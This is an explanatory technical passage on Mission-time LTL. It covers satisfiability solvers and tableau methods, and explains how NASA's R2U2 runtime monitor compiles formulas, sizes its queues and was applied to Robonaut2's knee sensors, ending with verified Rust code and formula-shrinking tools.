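The random formulas had lengths from 20 to 100 and used one to five propositions, and they varied in how often Until appeared. The LTL and LTLf translations were uncompetitive even on these small intervals because writing out the formulas alone took too long. Producing the SMV model took about as long as producing the input for Z3.

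KLIVE lost its lead as the intervals grew. In a separate test on sets of 200 random formulas, Li and colleagues raised the largest allowed bound from 100 to 1,000. With bounds of up to 600, nuXmv crashed on more than half of the formulas. Difficulty also depends on the number of temporal operators, so nuXmv might still be able to solve the drone's requirement, which has only two operators but a bound of 1,800.

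Z3 didn't run into this limit on the NASA and Boeing requirements, even with bounds of up to 100,000. Li and colleagues also tested Z3 on a version of the translation that replaces each function f_p with an array, and it was only slightly slower. The choice of encoding had mattered much more in Rozier and Vardi's earlier work on LTL. C2PO, the compiler that prepares MLTL formulas for R2U2, also uses Z3 to check satisfiability.

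The MLTL0 heuristic made almost no difference to BMC and slowed KLIVE down. A likely reason is that the added constraints do not make the model smaller. The proof that MLTL0 has a lower complexity class saves memory by storing a countdown as one number, but the SMV model has a separate variable for every value the countdown can take, so this encoding does not benefit in practice.

Li and colleagues compared the verdicts of all the solvers and found no disagreements apart from crashes. The comparison also helped them find a fault in their use of BMC. nuXmv's developers told them that its BMC command did not ensure that counterexamples to properties such as □ ¬Tail were infinite runs, and that adding the line "FAIRNESS TRUE" to the model should fix this.

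### How far the results carry over to real requirements

The 63 requirements from NASA and Boeing were originally LTL formulas without time limits. Li and colleagues gave each temporal operator a random interval, so the formulas have a realistic logical structure but unrealistic timing. Engineers choose bounds that relate to one another, as when one requirement gives the drone 30 seconds to land and another keeps it in the air for 60. Random intervals will seldom reproduce such conflicts. They also seldom start at 0, although Li and colleagues say that intervals starting at 0 are more common in practice.

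They report that 98% of the formulas in the first three sets were satisfiable, but elsewhere they put the ratio of satisfiable to unsatisfiable formulas in the random set at about four to one. These figures can't both be right, because the random set makes up more than nine-tenths of the total. Either way, most of the formulas were satisfiable. This matches everyday use, where every check should return "satisfiable" if the requirements are sound. But engineers run the checks to find unsatisfiable formulas, and a solver has to rule out every possible trace to prove a formula unsatisfiable.

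The 800 conjunctions partly fill this gap. Li and colleagues built them from 26 common patterns, such as "every a must be followed by b", again with random intervals. They selected the 800 after a preliminary run had found them unsatisfiable, so the set probably leaves out formulas that no solver could settle in time.

Their explanation for BMC's slower times on the random set is also hard to accept, though this doesn't affect the measured times themselves. They say BMC is slower because most of these formulas need satisfying traces of more than 1,000 states. But with bounds of at most 100, a formula needs at least ten nested temporal operators to depend on step 1000, and few random formulas are likely to require all of those operators to reach their maximum bounds.

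### A tableau that skips time steps

Melani and colleagues published an independent alternative in 2025 for Signal Temporal Logic with bounded intervals and whole-number time. It covers MLTL if the signals are only true or false. The method builds a tableau, a tree in which every node has a time and a list of formulas that must be true from then on. The tree branches when a formula can be satisfied in two ways. A branch fails if a node's list contains a contradiction or a deadline has passed, and succeeds once no temporal formulas remain.

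The method examines three of the 10,002 time steps in Li and colleagues' example. The tree starts at time 0 with two branches. In one, p is false immediately, which contradicts □[0,10000] p. In the other, p is true now and will be false later. Nothing new can happen until an interval ends, so the method jumps to time 10000. It rejects the branch where p is false there, moves on to 10001, and finds that p can be false because the □ interval has ended.

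Nested operators limit these jumps. In the drone's requirement, every second can create a new landing deadline, so the method must go through the first 30 seconds one at a time, until the pattern of open deadlines repeats, before it can jump to second 1800. The implementation also stores lists of formulas that have already failed, so it can abandon a branch when they recur.

Melani and colleagues compared their Python tableau program with the first-order translation on benchmarks from Li and colleagues, with a limit of 120 seconds per formula. The benchmarks were the 63 NASA and Boeing requirement sets and two sets of 4,000 random formulas, one of them with all intervals starting at 0. Z3 solved slightly more of the NASA and Boeing formulas. The tableau did far better on the random ones, even though starting Python added at least 0.3 seconds to each run. Melani and colleagues suggest that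 Z3 handles large amounts of ordinary logic better, while the tableau is better with several very long intervals, and they propose using the two together.

They also tested nine sets of STL requirements against an SMT encoding that has separate variables for every time step. The tableau was faster on eight. On 37 requirements for a satellite's attitude control, which together reach 13,799 steps into the future, the tableau took 1.9 seconds, while the SMT encoding hit the 120-second limit. Without the jumps, the tableau also timed out. It was slower only on the railroad requirements, taking 0.24 seconds against 0.14, because ♦ inside □ creates many branches and the contradiction forces the method to close them all.

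These times may be misleading, because Zamponi and colleagues later found that the program reports some unsatisfiable formulas as satisfiable, and stopping early with that wrong answer would make it look fast. Melani and colleagues give a proof that their method is correct, so the error must be in either the program or the proof.

They also call their logic's satisfiability problem EXPSPACE-complete, which would probably make it harder than MLTL's. The lower bound they cite is for MTL, which allows intervals without an upper limit. With bounded intervals, guessing a trace and checking it takes exponential time, as for MLTL, so the problem is in NEXPTIME.

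### Bit-vectors

Rozier's group returned to the problem with a different encoding. In *Scalable MLTL Runtime Monitoring and Satisfiability via Bit-Vector Encoding*, Johannsen, Jones and colleagues (2025) use bit-vectors both to check satisfiability and to monitor a running system. They presented it that October at FMCAD, a conference on formal methods in computer-aided design.

A bit-vector is a fixed-length row of zeros and ones. SMT solvers can reason about bit-vectors, and processors can combine many bits in one instruction. The history of a proposition fits into a row with one bit per time step, and bounded operators become shifts of that row. To compute ♦[0,1] landing for all time steps at once, a program shifts the row for landing by one place and combines it with the original using a bitwise "or". Shifting the result by two places and combining again gives ♦[0,3] landing. Further shifts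 of 4, 8 and 15 places extend the window to [0,7], [0,15] and [0,30], so the drone's deadline takes five shifts instead of thirty nested Nexts.

The number of operations thus grows much more slowly than the interval, but each row still needs one bit for every relevant time step. The drone's requirement takes 1,831 bits for each of its two propositions. The first-order translation doesn't need these bits because its input contains only the bounds.

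### Describing, dividing and relaxing

A solver that finds a formula satisfiable returns one example trace, which may not reveal that the formula differs from what its author intended. Z3's example is also hard to read because it consists of function definitions, which Li and colleagues planned to convert into a more usable form. WEST, a tool by Elwing and colleagues, instead describes all the traces that satisfy a formula. Kosaian and colleagues explain that it produces regular expressions (patterns for strings of symbols) for these traces and for those that violate the formula. With 1 for true, 0 for false and s for either, the two-state traces that satisfy ♦[0,1] p match 1s or s1. An engineer can check these patterns for behaviour that the requirement should have excluded.

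The patterns 1s and s1 overlap, because both match 11. Language partitioning divides the satisfying traces of a formula into groups that do not overlap. For ♦[0,30] landing, the groups could be the traces on which landing first becomes true in seconds 0 to 9, in seconds 10 to 19, and in seconds 20 to 30. A tester who takes a trace from each group covers early, middle and late landings.

Rozier's question of how many conflicting requirements an engineer can keep is called maximum satisfiability. The drone's two requirements and the added ♦[0,1800] low_battery can't all be satisfied together, but any two of them can, so the answer is two. An ordinary satisfiability checker can find this by trying every combination, but 30 requirements have over a billion combinations.

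## How R2U2 evaluates formulas during a mission

A solver on the ground can use an hour and 8 GB of memory on the drone's requirement, but a monitor in flight has to keep up with the sensors on whatever computing power the aircraft can spare. R2U2 therefore does most of the work before the mission, when its compiler, C2PO (Configuration Compiler for Property Organization), analyses the formulas. During the mission, R2U2 runs a short list of instructions at each time step. R2U2 originally stood for Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit, though the *Overview* page of its documentation now gives the second word as "Reconfigurable".

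### From a formula to a stream of verdicts

An engineer gives C2PO a text file that declares the inputs and lists the formulas. An example in R2U2's command-line guide has two true-or-false inputs, a and b, and the formula F[1,2] (a && b), which is ♦[1,2](a ∧ b) in logical notation. Inputs can also be numbers, which an optional module, the Booleanizer, turns into propositions, for instance by comparing a battery's charge with a threshold.

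C2PO parses each formula into a syntax tree with a node for every proposition and operator. If a subformula occurs twice, C2PO keeps one copy and lets both parents read its results. For example, (¬□[0,3] p) U[0,5] (□[0,3] p) needs four instructions instead of six. Kempa, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of this sharing on the 10,000 random formulas that Li and colleagues had used (*Embedding Online Runtime Verification for Fault Disambiguation on Robonaut2*, 2020). Sharing reduced the number of nodes by 27% but the memory for storing results by only 4%.

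C2PO also rewrites formulas into equivalent ones that need fewer resources and, if the engineer has installed Z3, can check that they are satisfiable. It then writes the instructions to a binary file, which R2U2 loads. Because the formulas are in this file rather than in the monitor's program, engineers can change a requirement without rebuilding the monitor.

R2U2 evaluates the formula afresh from every time step. In the guide's example, the input has eight steps, numbered 0 to 7, and a and b are both true only at steps 3 and 7. R2U2 produces these verdicts:

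| Input received up to | Output (time, verdict) | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | (0, false) | a ∧ b is false at steps 1 and 2 |
| Step 3 | (2, true) | Step 3 is in the windows for starts 1 and 2 |
| Step 5 | (3, false) | a ∧ b is false at steps 4 and 5 |
| Step 6 | (4, false) | a ∧ b is false at steps 5 and 6 |
| Step 7 | (6, true) | Step 7 is in the windows for starts 5 and 6 |

When R2U2 reaches the same verdict for several start times at once, it outputs only the last, so (2, true) also covers start 1. It outputs nothing at step 4 because start 3 still depends on step 5. Start 7 never gets a verdict because the input ends before its window opens.

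### Queues and the memory they need

R2U2's implementation guide uses the formula (□[0,3] ψ) U[2,4] ξ to explain how results move through the tree. The Until node is at the top, with the □ node on its left and ξ on its right, and ψ is below the □ node. C2PO produces four computation instructions, one per node, and six configuration instructions, which set memory sizes and interval bounds at start-up. At every time step, R2U2 runs the four computation instructions from the bottom of the tree to the top.

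The two inputs to Until can arrive at different times. R2U2 can evaluate ξ at step 10 immediately, but it may not have the value of □[0,3] ψ at step 10 until step 13. Each node therefore writes its results to a queue, which its parent reads. Each entry holds a verdict and a time. If a queue contains (true, 3) and (false, 7), the subformula is false from step 4 to step 7. If it is false again at step 8, R2U2 changes the 7 to an 8 instead of adding an entry.

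C2PO works out how long each queue must be from the delays in the tree. The worst-case propagation delay of a formula is the largest number of further time steps that R2U2 may have to wait before its verdict is final:

- For a proposition, it is 0.
- For ¬φ, it is the delay of φ.
- For φ ∧ ψ and φ ∨ ψ, it is the larger of the two delays.
- For □[a,b] φ and ♦[a,b] φ, it is b plus the delay of φ.
- For φ U[a,b] ψ and φ R[a,b] ψ, it is b plus the larger of the two delays.

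The best-case delay follows the same rules but uses a instead of b and the smaller delay instead of the larger. To size a node's queue, C2PO takes the largest worst-case delay among the node's siblings (nodes with the same parent), subtracts the node's own best-case delay, replaces a negative result with 0, and adds 1.

| Node | Best-case delay | Worst-case delay | Queue slots |
|---|---|---|---|
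| ψ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| □[0,3] ψ | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| ξ | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| (□[0,3] ψ) U[2,4] ξ | 2 | 7 | 1 |

The queue for ξ needs four slots because its results may have to wait three steps for the matching results from □[0,3] ψ. The whole formula needs seven slots.

For the drone, the worst-case delay is 30 steps for low_battery → ♦[0,30] landing and 1,800 + 30 = 1,830 steps for □[0,1800](low_battery → ♦[0,30] landing). The longer delay requires almost no extra memory. C2PO turns the implication into ¬low_battery ∨ ♦[0,30] landing, so results for ¬low_battery may have to be stored for 30 steps until its sibling, ♦[0,30] landing, has a result, which requires 31 slots. The other five nodes need one slot each, for a total of 36. The □ has no sibling, so its queue would still need only one slot if the mission lasted a week, although the time stamps would need more bits.

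Because every interval has an upper bound, the engineer can calculate before take-off how much memory R2U2 will use and how long any verdict can take. By contrast, there is no limit on how long a verdict on the LTL formula ♦ landing can take. Johannsen and colleagues' bit-vector encoding also depends on finite intervals.

### When a verdict comes too late

If the drone's battery runs low at second 1200 and the drone does not land, R2U2 reports the violation at second 1230, because the violation is not certain until the 30 seconds have passed. The battery may be flat by then.

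R2U2 can take even longer to confirm that the full requirement holds from second 0. It cannot do so until at least second 1800, and perhaps not until second 1830, by which time a half-hour battery is exhausted. The operator can avoid this wait by leaving out □[0,1800], because R2U2 evaluates low_battery → ♦[0,30] landing from every second anyway and returns each verdict within 30 seconds. Adding low_battery → ♦[0,20] landing as an early warning would leave ten seconds to react before the 30-second deadline.

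Another remedy is to predict the missing inputs. CPS-VO, a website for research on systems that combine software and physical machinery, describes one of Rozier's projects, which adds predictive models to monitors so that they can trigger a response by its deadline. The reliability of such a response would depend on the model as well as the formula.

### Robonaut2's knee

Kempa and colleagues developed the queues for Robonaut2, a humanoid robot that worked alongside astronauts on the International Space Station. Springs in its leg joints help limit the force it applies, and its controller estimates that force from position sensors. These sensors sometimes started up with an error of about 2.1 radians (120 degrees). The controller treated the error as a dangerous load and froze the robot mid-task until ground staff in Houston found the cause. Robonaut2 needed to distinguish a bad sensor from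 a real load by itself, because the wrong response could be disastrous.

NASA was not going to send up new hardware, so the monitor had to share an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure, with the existing joint controller without disturbing it. Even the most compact configuration of the earlier R2U2 was too big. The redesigned version fitted, but it raised the use of the chip's logic from 51.2% to 79.81% and the number of occupied memory blocks from 2 to 27 out of 32. Its queues could hold at most 20 entries, too few for the drone's requirement, which takes 31.

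Each knee has two absolute position sensors and an encoder that tracks the motor. Robonaut2's engineers first described the fault in plain language: if the two sensors differ by more than 1 radian, the one that does not match the encoder is wrong. Kempa and colleagues wrote this in MLTL, with □[0,3] around the comparisons so that a momentary glitch would not raise an alarm. A Robonaut2 on the ground later developed the same fault. In the recording, the reading from the encoder, which the rule uses to identify the faulty sensor, jumped to an impossible 998 radians.

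The second version treats this jump as the sign of a fault. It divides each sensor's range into six regions of about 1 radian and blames a sensor whose region changes when the encoder jumps. For the first sensor and region n, the formula is

(aₙ ∧ ¬e) ∧ □[1,2](¬aₙ ∧ e) → APS1Fault

where aₙ means that the sensor is in region n, and e means that the encoder reads more than 100. There are twelve such formulas, six for each sensor. They have many parts in common, so sharing reduced the instructions from 154 to 100 and the queue slots from 196 to 142.

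The published table appears to have two mistakes. The formulas for the second sensor check the first sensor's region after the jump, and the region boundaries cover only −π to 0 instead of −π to π. The version that ran on the robot was presumably correct, since it passed its tests.

Kempa and colleagues used an MLTL solver to confirm that the formulas were not valid, then played the recorded faults through Robonaut2 hardware on loan from NASA. R2U2 detected the fault and raised no false alarms during normal operation. But they had revised the formulas after studying recordings of the fault, so the result is weaker evidence than a test on new faults would be. The test also took place on the ground. Kosaian and colleagues go further than Kempa and colleagues' own account, writing that NASA used MLTL for protocols embedded in the robot's knee on the space station.

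### Other aircraft and spacecraft

Aurandt, Rozier and Jones (2025), in *R2U2 Playground*, say that R2U2 has been "successfully deployed on-board" Robonaut2 and several other systems. They apply "deployed" to several kinds of use, without separating flights from ground tests. Kosaian and colleagues list projects that specified requirements in MLTL, but R2U2 did not necessarily check those requirements during a mission.

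| System | Use of MLTL or R2U2 | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Swift and DragonEye, NASA drones | R2U2 | Reported on-board deployment; the 2014 Swift work used flight data |
| Nova Somnium, a sounding rocket, and CySat-I, a small satellite, both from Iowa State | R2U2 | Reported on-board deployment |
| Robonaut2 | R2U2 | Hardware test on the ground |
| Lunar Gateway's Vehicle System Manager | MLTL for requirements, R2U2 for monitoring | Development; the station has not flown |
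| A Japanese space agency satellite mission | MLTL for requirements | Private correspondence |
| Small satellites and landers | MLTL for requirements | Case study |

The drones, the rocket and CySat-I are the likeliest examples of R2U2 working in flight.

The Gateway team's work is the most substantial adoption outside Rozier's laboratory. NASA's engineers had written the requirements for the Vehicle System Manager, the software meant to run the station when no crew is aboard, in English as assume-guarantee contracts. These state what each component can rely on from its surroundings and what it must then deliver. The engineers chose MLTL to make the contracts precise, and Kosaian and colleagues report that they also run R2U2 for on-board checks and to check timelines on the ground. The station's future is uncertain. agent-techport's *FO Portfolio Tracker*, an unofficial list of NASA-funded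 technology, marked work for Gateway's HALO living quarters as paused in 2026.

### Testing monitors with formula progression

Testing a monitor requires a formula, an input trace and the correct verdicts. Li and Rozier's *MLTL Benchmark Generation via Formula Progression* presents an algorithm that generates all three. Formula progression evaluates a formula by rewriting it after each state as the condition that the rest of the trace must satisfy. On the trace {p}, {p}, {}, the formula □[0,2] p becomes □[0,1] p after the first state, □[0,0] p after the second and false after the third. Progression uses the same rules as unfolding a formula into LTLf, except that the program fills in the known state at each step. Li and Rozier submitted the algorithm to the 2018 Runtime Verification Benchmark Competition as a way to generate test cases.

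Kosaian and colleagues later checked its proofs with the proof assistant Isabelle and found missing assumptions. One affected theorem was that a trace satisfies a formula exactly when progressing the formula through the trace leaves a formula equivalent to true. An affected corollary was that if a trace satisfies a formula, so does every longer trace that begins with it.

The formula □[0,1] p is a counterexample to both under the 2019 definition. It is true on the one-state trace {p}, because only position 0 exists. But progression leaves □[0,0] p, which is not equivalent to true, and □[0,1] p becomes false if an empty state follows {p}. Under the later definition that Kosaian and colleagues use, □[0,1] p is false on {p}, so their example is □[1,3] false, which is true on a one-state trace and false on any longer one.

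Both claims hold if the trace is at least as long as the formula's computation length, a number of time steps after which later states cannot change its truth value. For □[0,1] p this is 2, and for the drone's requirement it is 1,831. Computation length is usually one more than the worst-case propagation delay, because it also counts the current state, but for Until and Release it can be shorter. For example, (□[0,3] ψ) U[2,4] ξ has a worst-case delay of 7, and its computation length is also 7, not 8. Only ξ matters at position 4, the last in the window, so R2U2 needs the value of □[0,3] ψ only up to position 3, where it depends on states up to position 6.

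The original proof of the first theorem took six lines, and the Isabelle version takes about 1,000. The correction makes little difference to R2U2, which assumes more input will follow and waits for it. It does matter to a tester with a short trace, because the list of correct verdicts may include starting times for which R2U2 has not yet reached a verdict. A newer benchmark generator, FPROGG, extends the 2018 method but has no machine-checked proof. Kosaian and colleagues left the algorithm unchanged. Isabelle can export their verified version as a working program, which could be used to check FPROGG's answers.

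### Errors in R2U2 and the Rust version

R2U2's own code had mistakes too. Aurandt, Jones and Rozier (2025), in *Towards a Safe, Verified Runtime Monitor for Embedded Systems*, found several while writing complete proofs by hand. Some were in reading from and writing to the queues, for which the 2020 paper gave no proofs, though it gave them for the temporal operators. In the published algorithm, a queue with one slot always appeared empty to its reader, and three of the four queues in the Until example have only one slot. Version 3.0 of R2U2 still had faults of this kind, but two extra slots in every queue masked them. The extra slots raise the example's total from 7 to 15.

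The old Until operator could also report verdicts later than necessary. If ξ is true at the start of its window, (□[0,3] ψ) U[2,4] ξ is true regardless of ψ. The old operator still waited for the value of □[0,3] ψ, which could take three more steps, but the new one reports the verdict immediately.

The new version is written in Rust, a language that prevents many of the memory errors possible in C, and it can run on small processors without an operating system. It handles more operators directly, so it needs fewer instructions. Release and "or" now take one instruction instead of four, and an implication takes two instead of three. Aurandt and colleagues also checked the code for 25 operators with Verus, a tool that proves that Rust code meets stated conditions. R2U2 interprets whatever formula C2PO gives it, so these proofs do not have to be repeated for each new requirement. The proofs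 do not cover C2PO, so a mistake there could still give R2U2 the wrong formula.

### Help with writing and shrinking formulas

The R2U2 Playground is a website where an engineer can enter a formula and a trace and step through them in either direction. It draws the verdicts on a timeline and shows the syntax tree, so a student can see why a verdict is not yet available. Its developers added a way to describe many identical time steps in one line because users at NASA requested it. They have used the website in teaching and shared it with NASA, Kansas State University and Collins Aerospace.

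Before monitoring begins, an engineer can write a requirement in restricted English and use FRET, a NASA tool, to turn it into a formula. Kosaian and colleagues describe FRET as a way to obtain more accurate MLTL specifications. Another NASA tool, Ogma, can generate monitoring software from these formulas. R2U2 can monitor them instead if every temporal operator has a finite bound.

Rozier's group is also trying to make the compiled monitors smaller. *Shrinking Mission-time LTL Runtime Monitors with Equality Saturation* (Johannsen and Rozier, 2026) applies equality saturation, a technique that compilers use to optimize programs. It keeps all the equivalent versions of a formula that it finds in one compact structure and chooses the smallest at the end. An ordinary rewriting program replaces the formula at each step and may discard a version that would have led to a better one. For example,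 □[0,5] □[0,3] p is equivalent to □[0,8] p, which needs one fewer node. The number of versions can grow exponentially, but the search takes place on the ground, before C2PO produces the instructions. R2U2's public code already includes equality saturation as an option.
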